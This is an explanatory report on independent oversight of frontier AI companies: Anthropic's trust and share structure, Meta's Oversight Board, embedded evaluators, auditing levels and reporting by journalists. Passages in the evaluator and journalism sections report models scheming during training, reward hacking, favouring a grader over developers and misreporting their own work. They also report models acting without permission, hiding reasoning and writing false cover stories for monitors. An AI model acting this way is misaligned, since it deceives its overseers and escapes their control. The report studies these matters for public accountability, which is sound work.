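Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI before the crisis and already designed a different arrangement. Their justification resembles the argument that a company should not decide alone about risks it imposes on others. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harms it causes them, but the general public cannot because it has no contract with the company. The larger the harms to the public, the less Anthropic expects ordinary corporate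 rules to serve the public, and it counts "fundamental threats to humanity" among the harms AI might cause.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors, but they do not run the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped draft the arrangement as outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this power was to grow from one of five directors to two and then three. The trustees can ask for any information they reasonably need, although Anthropic may withhold some of it, for example to protect its customers' secrets.

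Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors in consultation with the company. They serve one-year terms, which Morley and colleagues present as a way to make sure their peers reevaluate them often. Short terms also make it easy to drop a trustee who causes trouble.

| Trustee | Background | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Global health | From 2023 |
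| Kanika Bahl | Development charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Effective altruism organizations | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | From 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | From January 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former head of the US Federal Reserve | From July 2026 |

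One of the trust's five seats was still open when Bernanke joined, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees are distinguished, but none since Christiano left has been a specialist in making AI systems safe. Cuéllar, who helped lead California's working group on frontier AI, comes closest. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi calls the trust a good governance body and "not an AI safety body". The trust picks directors, who can hire engineers, but it also has to approve some of Anthropic's decisions about risk, so the trustees themselves need to be able to recognize a weak technical argument.

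The directors the trust has appointed to Anthropic's board have mostly come from business and government. They include Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis. When Narasimhan joined in April 2026, Anthropic announced that these directors now made up a majority of the board.

The trustees cannot hold a stake in Anthropic, but the directors they choose can. Hastings holds 9,410 shares, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more in the public offering, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports. Money in such a fund must go to charity, so he would not profit personally from that purchase. Even so, a director may find it harder to vote for an expensive pause if his charity's money depends on the share price.

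### Whether the trust is powerless

In 2024 the website AI Lab Watch published an essay titled *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic had acknowledged that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it had published neither the size of that supermajority nor the trust agreement. If investors could abolish the trust whenever it cost them money, the trustees might never try to act against investors' interests.

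The author then obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware and published the missing numbers in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*. From November 2025, stockholders had two ways to change the trust's powers in the charter. One required 85% of the voting shares, excluding the trust's own. The other required three separate votes: 75% of the founders' voting stock, half of the earliest investors' preferred stock, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. Both also required approval from at least three-quarters of the board.

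The last requirement protects the trust well once it has chosen most of the directors. On a board of five, three-quarters means four votes, so at least two of the trust's three directors would have to agree to weaken the trust. The author also learned that another clause that had worried him, which let some stockholders enforce the trust agreement in court, was apparently normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trust broke its own rules. He came to think the voting thresholds were reasonable but still wanted to see the agreement.

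The trust was also slow to use its power. It was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce one until May 2024. It gained the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024, but the directors it elected did not become a majority until April 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* describes a statement in which the Center for AI Safety and its supporters, including two Nobel laureates, attacked this change. The center's director has advised xAI, a competitor, but the change is not in dispute. No trustee publicly objected to it.

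Fried thinks the stockholders' power to end the trust is a good thing. He calls it a kill switch and expects trustees to back off when investors strongly object, which would avoid a crisis like OpenAI's. Backing off is probably sensible in routine disputes. But Anthropic created the trust for extreme events, when protecting the public might require a pause that costs investors billions, and trustees who always back off would not insist on one.

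### Votes for the trust and votes for the founders

Anthropic's share-offering filing of October 2026 made the company's founders a third power alongside the trust and the investors. The first confidential draft left control with the trust, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A later draft added a single share for the seven founders that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, however many shares the company sells.

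| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share and at most 49.9% in total |
| F | A company made up of the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters |
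| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that general matters include electing the directors the trust does not choose. So the trust fills most of the board and the founders can fill the rest. People who buy shares on the stock exchange cannot elect a director against the founders' wishes. The founders decide by majority how to vote their share. If they cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as everyone else's.

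The founders' control would end after a 450-day transition if fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row. Their special share and the employees' class would then disappear, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust would keep its power over the board, and directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. But the founders have no deadline to leave, and by their own forecasts the most dangerous years are likely to come while they are still in charge.

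Until then, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, as thezvi reads the filing. The employees' votes depend mostly on how many shares they have pledged to charity. At OpenAI in 2023, employees overturned the board's decision by threatening to leave. On this reading, Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote in such a conflict.

These disclosures largely answer the original criticism. Ordinary investors have little power over the trust, so it is well protected from people who only want a higher share price. But it is much less protected from the founders, whom it would have to restrain if they went too far. A check that works only while the founders agree with it still leaves the public relying on their judgment, even if they care more about safety than most investors do, as Anthropic might plausibly argue.

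The trust also cannot directly fire the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to elect directors willing to do so. Anthropic told TheWrap in 2023 that the "LTBT could not remove the CEO or President" (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*), and the same is true under the new filing. Even if the directors fired Amodei, he would not automatically lose his place among the founders who control the special share.

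During the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's general counsel told anxious investors that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, TIME reports. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that it could. Hadfield seems closer to the truth, because Anthropic's directors can still fire a popular chief executive and its staff can still threaten to leave.

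The public offering also made Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, because the trust controls most of the board. That status excuses it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

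### Meta's Oversight Board

Unlike OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust, the Oversight Board regularly explains its decisions to the public. Meta set up the board to review what the company allows on Facebook and Instagram. Meta chose the first co-chairs, then selected the other early members with them. It funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has already paid in if it dislikes a ruling.

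Meta must comply when the Oversight Board orders it to restore or remove a post, unless doing so would break the law. On general policy the board can only advise, but Meta must reply in public. By July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and by its own count Meta had adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. These figures come from *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* by Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of the board. The 75% figure does not distinguish a small change in wording from a costly change in policy.

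The board's first major test was Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The board upheld the suspension but told Meta not to leave its length open-ended, and gave the company six months to decide on a proper penalty. Meta then set the suspension at two years. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticized Meta for acting hastily but had no power to stop the changes.

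Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to create similar bodies, which would have permanent funding and would have to publish their reasoning. Members would come from around the world and serve fixed terms, and the company could not dismiss them without cause. Some of the bodies' decisions would bind the company, and it would have to respond publicly to the rest. Yoshino and Lemos praise Anthropic's trust as innovative but say it works in "near-total opacity".

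As members of the board, they naturally favor its design, but their point about giving reasons is strong. Anyone can read the board's rulings and argue that they are wrong, but nobody outside Anthropic can do that with the trust's judgments on risk. OpenAI's directors might also have kept more support in 2023 if they had been in the habit of explaining their decisions.

The board's procedures would have to change to work for dangerous AI models. The board usually reviews a post after Meta has acted, and Meta can restore the post if the board finds a mistake. A company cannot undo the release of a model whose weights people have downloaded. A similar body for AI would have to rule before training or release, under time pressure, using evidence it could only partly publish. It could still publish who decided, what standard they applied and whether the company complied.

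### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

The other large developers give outsiders less power over AI. Google reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014, but it never published the members' names. DeepMind then spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, but the talks failed in 2021. Internal councils at Google DeepMind now review its research and safety work. Its parent company, Alphabet, has an ordinary corporate board, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the shareholder votes.

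In 2016, as DeepMind began to handle British patients' records, it appointed nine unpaid outside reviewers to examine its health business. They could question staff, commission audits and publish what they found, and they produced two annual reports. The reviewers had real access, but the company could end the panel by reorganizing, as happened after Google took over the health business in late 2018.

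Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by 2024. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that the share offering of xAI's parent company, SpaceX, concentrated power in Musk's hands. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, at least have to persuade one another.

Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and no outside body can stop the company from training or releasing a model. The Oversight Board deals with what people post, including material made with AI. The Straits Times points to the risk of ignoring outside pressure. For years Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue.

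### Journalists among the members

Journalists have served on some of these bodies, but not on any that could stop a dangerous model.

| Body | Strongest power | Journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Google's advisory council, 2019 | Advise | None |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2023 | Decide | None |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Block a release | None known |
| Anthropic's trust | Elect most directors and block some decisions | None |
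| DeepMind's health reviewers, 2016–2018 | Inspect | The editor of a medical journal |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Decide on single posts | Several |

The Oversight Board's first members in 2020 included Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of The Guardian, and Endy Bayuni, a senior editor at The Jakarta Post. Their experience was relevant because editors decide every day what to publish. DeepMind's reviewers included Richard Horton, a doctor who edits The Lancet. In 2025 OpenAI appointed Monica Lozano, a former newspaper publisher, to a temporary commission that advised on the nonprofit's charitable work, not on model safety.

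Anthropic describes its trustees' fields as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and a journalist who covers one of these could arguably qualify. She would learn things about the company that outside reporters cannot, but she would presumably have to keep most of them confidential.

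## Outside evaluators inside the companies

Trustees and directors rarely test models themselves, so they rely on what managers tell them. Outside evaluators are independent experts who examine models and records directly and sometimes talk to staff. They report what they find but do not decide what the company does next. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced embedded evaluators, who are supposed to have ongoing access to a company's systems and staff, much as an employee does. The two companies' terms differ a good deal.

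### From access to publication

OpenAI has let outsiders test unfinished models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it had outside teams test how well the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and hack computers. In such tests, evaluators typically send questions to a nearly finished model for days or weeks. They see how the model behaves but little of how the company trained it or what company staff have noticed.

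METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of a deeper assessment. It examines how much AI was speeding up the development of Anthropic's next models, the feedback loop behind recursive self-improvement. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

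METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It measured progress with an index that combines many tests into one score. When METR included every developer's models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup but called that judgment very uncertain.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose any removals and whether the findings depended on the missing information. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR added a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

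Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR.

Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had done a lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review but removed nothing. The drawback of deeper access is that more of an evaluator's conclusions may rest on things she cannot show, so the public has to take more on trust from her instead of from the company.

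### Anthropic's terms

Amodei promised embedded evaluators in his September essay. A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic says it wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. An evaluator can read the secret material and tell the public what it means.

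Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted content.

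Other evaluators get less access than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic plans an arrangement for evaluators who would see more than SecureBio but less than METR and could publish without approval. It is also working with Faculty, which is Accenture's AI business, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

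Reuters reported earlier that week that, in negotiations over these terms, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with four organizations:

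- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, or those of their successors.
- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It also intends to test the company's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success.
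- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers these good choices but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi and whose reading of Anthropic's share filing came up earlier, welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to adopt it, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise.

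Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, since a company's most capable models are often unreleased.

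Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.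 Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation is not truly independent if its subject has the final say on much of what investigators examine. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' announcements confirm the restrictions the article lists.

The program does fill one important gap, because METR and Apollo can now look at training itself. When three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face breach in the summer, OpenAI first gave them two days on site and eventually six. They reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts, but the agreed scope excluded how the behavior had arisen in training, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. Because there was so much material, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they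 considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. In its own account, published the same day, OpenAI described complex cheating that became more common during a training run and that training then reinforced.

Apollo had asked for this in July. It argued that a model might start scheming, or covertly working against its developers, partway through training and then learn to hide this before anyone tests the finished version. In one scenario from Apollo's own research, a late version of a model from an OpenAI training run sided with the system grading it over its developers' wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version.

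### The terms side by side

METR and Transluce have the arrangements with the clearest published terms.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | METR took no payment for its November study, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| What can they see? | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with their raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
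| Who can cut text? | Anthropic, within narrow categories | OpenAI can request cuts to non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Who can end it? | Anthropic, which adopted the program voluntarily | It ends after six weeks, and any further work needs OpenAI's agreement |
| Can they stop a model? | No | No, but they can take concerns to a committee that can |

OpenAI's protocols also provide for disclosure periods, so the company can ask an assessor to delay publication.

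METR has much broader access than Transluce, but Transluce has one advantage on paper. Although it has no power of its own, it will give its full, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release. Transluce can also go directly to the committee if OpenAI's executives do not settle a dispute about access or redactions.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

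Google DeepMind has tried a different approach that protects both sides' secrets. If an evaluator sends test questions to a company, the company could train its model on them, and if the company hands over its model, the model could be stolen. In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose hardware can prove which program it is running. Both sides approved the program in advance. Google could not read the questions, AVERI could not copy the model, and only AVERI could grade the answers.

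MINT Research reports that this added less than 5% to the computing required, though legal agreements and code review took a lot of work. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, and they relied partly on Google's own services to verify that the enclave was secure. AVERI gave its results to Google confidentially, so the public learned that the method works but not how safe the model is. The model was also the cheapest in an older family, well behind the most advanced models. The technique could make testing more trustworthy, but evaluators would not learn from it what employees are worried about.

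Google and Meta also took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participant gave METR its most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one that left out any confidential details the companies had not approved. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model. Neither Microsoft nor xAI is publicly known to have embedded evaluators.

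### What the findings changed

The clearest case of an evaluator changing a company's practice is a modest one. In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and retrain. It tested how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it to do harm, and asked outsiders to criticize its method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 9. It at least partly addressed all six that METR considered most urgent. For instance, it corrected a test of biology protocols that had overestimated the models' performance and reran it on every model. OpenAI went on to release the model, and the review improved the evidence behind that decision.

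Anthropic judged in August that the risk from automated AI research was low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' report on the speedup. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's policy looked already crossed.

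McCandlish responded by promising a report on Anthropic's compliance with its own policy, along with new safety and security measures. Later that month Amodei announced the delay to the company's next training run, though the timing does not show that METR caused it. The exchange does show that an outsider with access can publicly dispute a company's reading of its own rules, which nobody could do from the published risk report alone.

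### Levels of assurance

An evaluator's approval could be based on three days with a chatbot or three months with a company's records. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) try to make that difference visible. They define an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. It should cover the whole company, because harm can come from a model the public never uses, weak security or poor decisions by managers.

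The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely mostly on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. As the levels rise, auditors take less on trust and examine more of the organization.

| Level | What it offers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited assurance, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
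| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a view of the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions and a wider range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's access at Anthropic arguably approaches AAL-2, while Transluce's pilot looks closer to AAL-1. Neither could reliably detect a company determined to deceive its evaluators. Evaluators can therefore offer only limited reassurance to the people who need it most, those who already distrust the companies.

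Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models. They want every finding to come with conditions for when it expires, and automatic monitoring between the larger reviews. They also propose an official body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees the firms that audit American public companies.

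### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compares outside evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks to work alongside employees. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic made the same comparison in October and conceded that it was imperfect.

Continuing presence is the strongest part of the analogy. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants a few outsiders to follow a company's Slack, sit in its cafeteria, search its logs and ask executives for meetings. Companies make many of the riskiest decisions, such as how to set up a training run, long before there is a product to test. Leicht writes that a Slack channel "would go quiet" if government officials joined it, and he thinks evaluators from the AI safety world would learn more because they know the culture and the staff will talk to them.

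Karpf answers that bank supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it, and that monitoring doesn't work without the threat of heavy fines. He expects Amodei's plan to resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with the energy company Enron. Andersen audited Enron's accounts while earning large fees from it, and failed to stop a fraud that brought both firms down. Karpf also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who writes that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

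Size is another difference. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, notes that large banks get whole teams of rotating examiners. He expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with an employee's volume of documents. In his experience, two auditors make real discoveries in the areas they reach but leave the rest unexamined.

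Karpf is right about power, but evaluators can publish their findings, which American bank examiners generally keep confidential. Examiners can work that way because their agency can order a bank to change. METR can't order a company to change, so it publishes, and investors, legislators and rival companies can act on what they read. The power to give orders doesn't guarantee results either, since the Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure in 2023 found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. But publicity works best when a company cares about its reputation and has not removed the most important evidence. A company under severe pressure may not care about its reputation, and then only someone with legal authority can stop it.

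Leicht proposes that the government require companies to admit evaluators, who would stay outside the government and have no authority themselves but could call an official who does. He accepts that evaluators may become too friendly with the companies they evaluate, and thinks this danger is greatest now, while companies can still choose whether to let them in. His plan depends on an administration that responds to evaluators' calls and uses its power well. Several governments have begun to require audits by law, and OpenAI links its own program to the White House accord that AI companies signed in September.

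### Money and a small pool of experts

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Salaries are harder to deal with. Karpf argues that if evaluators earn as much as their counterparts at Anthropic, the money will come from people with a stake in the company's success. If they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for a job there, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism.

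Money from other sources is part of the answer. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Before other costs, that would pay about 175 people for a year at $400,000 each, the amount Karpf has seen Anthropic offer junior staff. That pay would not match what companies offer their most sought-after engineers. If the donors have large investments in AI, Karpf's objection also applies to them.

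AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but accepts credits for using the models of six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Credits are worth money, but an evaluator can spend them only on the models it needs to study, so they are less likely than a fee to make it dependent on the companies. A whole profession of auditors would find it hard to refuse company cash, since donations are unlikely to pay for regular audits of every large developer. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI and is the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, has suggested that the industry could pay into a common fund, or that companies "can pay but not select" their auditors. The second idea would remove auditors' main incentive to please the companies they audit.

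People in this field often move between organizations. Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he founded AVERI. Dean Ball, one of his 47 co-authors, was then at a think tank and now works at OpenAI. Other co-authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, three of the four organizations that now assess OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the fourth, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

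None of this proves bias, and people who have built such systems are the most likely to notice a problem, but they may also share blind spots. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends waiting periods for people who move in either direction between companies and auditors, and OpenAI's protocols include them. These rules are hard to apply strictly when qualified people are scarce. Leicht thinks METR is the closest to being able to do the whole job and Apollo is making progress toward that, but he doubts anyone should rely on a single evaluator never to make a mistake.

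Each evaluator also gives thieves another possible way into a company's systems. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. This risk is a legitimate reason for a company to limit evaluators' access, but a company could also use it as an excuse.

### Facts and public values

Surveys show that people trust independent experts more than companies or politicians to govern AI. Evaluators have earned some of that trust on factual questions whose answers do not depend on what anyone wants, such as whether a model hides its reasoning or how fast a company's research is speeding up.

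But "low risk" is partly a value judgment. METR and Anthropic could agree on every probability, and the public could still disagree with them about what counts as low when the possible harm is extinction. METR also applied Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An evaluator who checks a company against its own rules can establish that it broke them, but not that the rules were strict enough.

Choosing what to evaluate also involves values. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors examine misuse, unintended behavior, security and social harms such as addiction to AI. OpenAI's four assessors concentrate on whether its models are aligned and whether its safeguards work. That priority is defensible after the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI and the assessors set it between themselves. A citizen panel could help choose what evaluators investigate without needing to understand how models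 are trained.

Anthropic's redactions raise the same problem. McCandlish called them a tradeoff between letting others check METR's work and helping rivals go faster. He may have struck the right balance, but he co-founded a company that benefits from keeping the redacted details secret. METR's researchers have seen the redacted material and could advise on how dangerous publishing it would be. Anthropic alone currently decides how much danger is worth accepting so that the public can check the evidence, even though this is not a technical question.

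## Journalists as the public's representatives

A reporter can publish whatever she can establish, whereas an outside evaluator can publish only what her agreement with the company allows. But the company doesn't have to tell the reporter anything, so she depends on employees who talk, documents that are leaked or released by a court, and executives who agree to interviews. How much a story proves, and whether it changes anything, depends a good deal on which of these sources it came from.

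### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the papers that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. According to her account, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the terms forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all the equity they had already earned. Futurism reprinted a passage in which Piper said this equity was likely worth millions of dollars.

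Altman apologized on X the next day. He confirmed that the exit papers had contained a provision about canceling equity, but said that OpenAI had never used it and that he had not known about it. Former employees then gave Piper company documents that carried the signatures of Altman and other senior executives, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. The signatures don't prove that Altman read the documents, but they made his claim of ignorance harder to accept. One separation letter stated plainly that a departing employee had to sign a release within 60 days to keep her equity. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer expired after a week.

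OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released most of them from their promise not to criticize the company. This is probably the clearest case of reporting that changed what an AI company did. Piper had the contracts, so OpenAI could not dismiss the story as a former employee's grievance. The remedy was also easy to grant, since OpenAI only had to give up a threat it said it had never carried out. A story that called for scrapping a new model would meet much more resistance.

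Before the reversal, criticizing OpenAI could cost a former employee most of her savings, so her silence was poor evidence that she had nothing to criticize. In July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of his company's severance agreements had also contained a promise not to disparage it, and he told the people who had signed them that they were free to raise safety concerns. Ordinary confidentiality terms, which protect technical secrets, still bind staff at both companies.

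### News that a company supplies

The Wall Street Journal's report of September 28, 2026, that OpenAI was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra rested on an interview the company gave, though it looked like a leak. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* carries the Journal's text, in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explains the decision on the record. She said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to press on with a task, or turn to outside tools, without asking permission. Jain described a trade-off, because a model that stops to ask too often is lazy and gives up on difficult tasks.

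OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, as Ray (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, so there is little doubt about the facts the Journal reported. But the Journal was reporting a decision that OpenAI had already made and had chosen to explain, a day before its annual developer conference. The article gave no test scores, and readers could not tell how far the model had fallen short or whether earlier models would have passed the same tests. It did include useful context that OpenAI had less reason to advertise. Many of the known incidents with agents involved internal models that the company never meant to release, so holding back a release would not have prevented them.

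Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had given news of a similar decision to another outlet. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company told Axios first that it was slowing the release of its Astra model because of potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Such arrangements are normal in business journalism, and readers do learn something true. But the company chooses the day and the reporter, and the first version of the story usually relies on the company's explanation.

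Other incidents, such as the hack of a German wiki that Reuters reported first, became public without the company's help. Three days before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Altman admitted that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026). He said the company was dealing with the most severe ones first. That may be so, but reporters who find incidents on their own give outsiders some way to check what a company has left until later.

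### Two Axios reports in November

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on November 24 that many employees of the two companies no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates. Her sources said some models had become difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some sources thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

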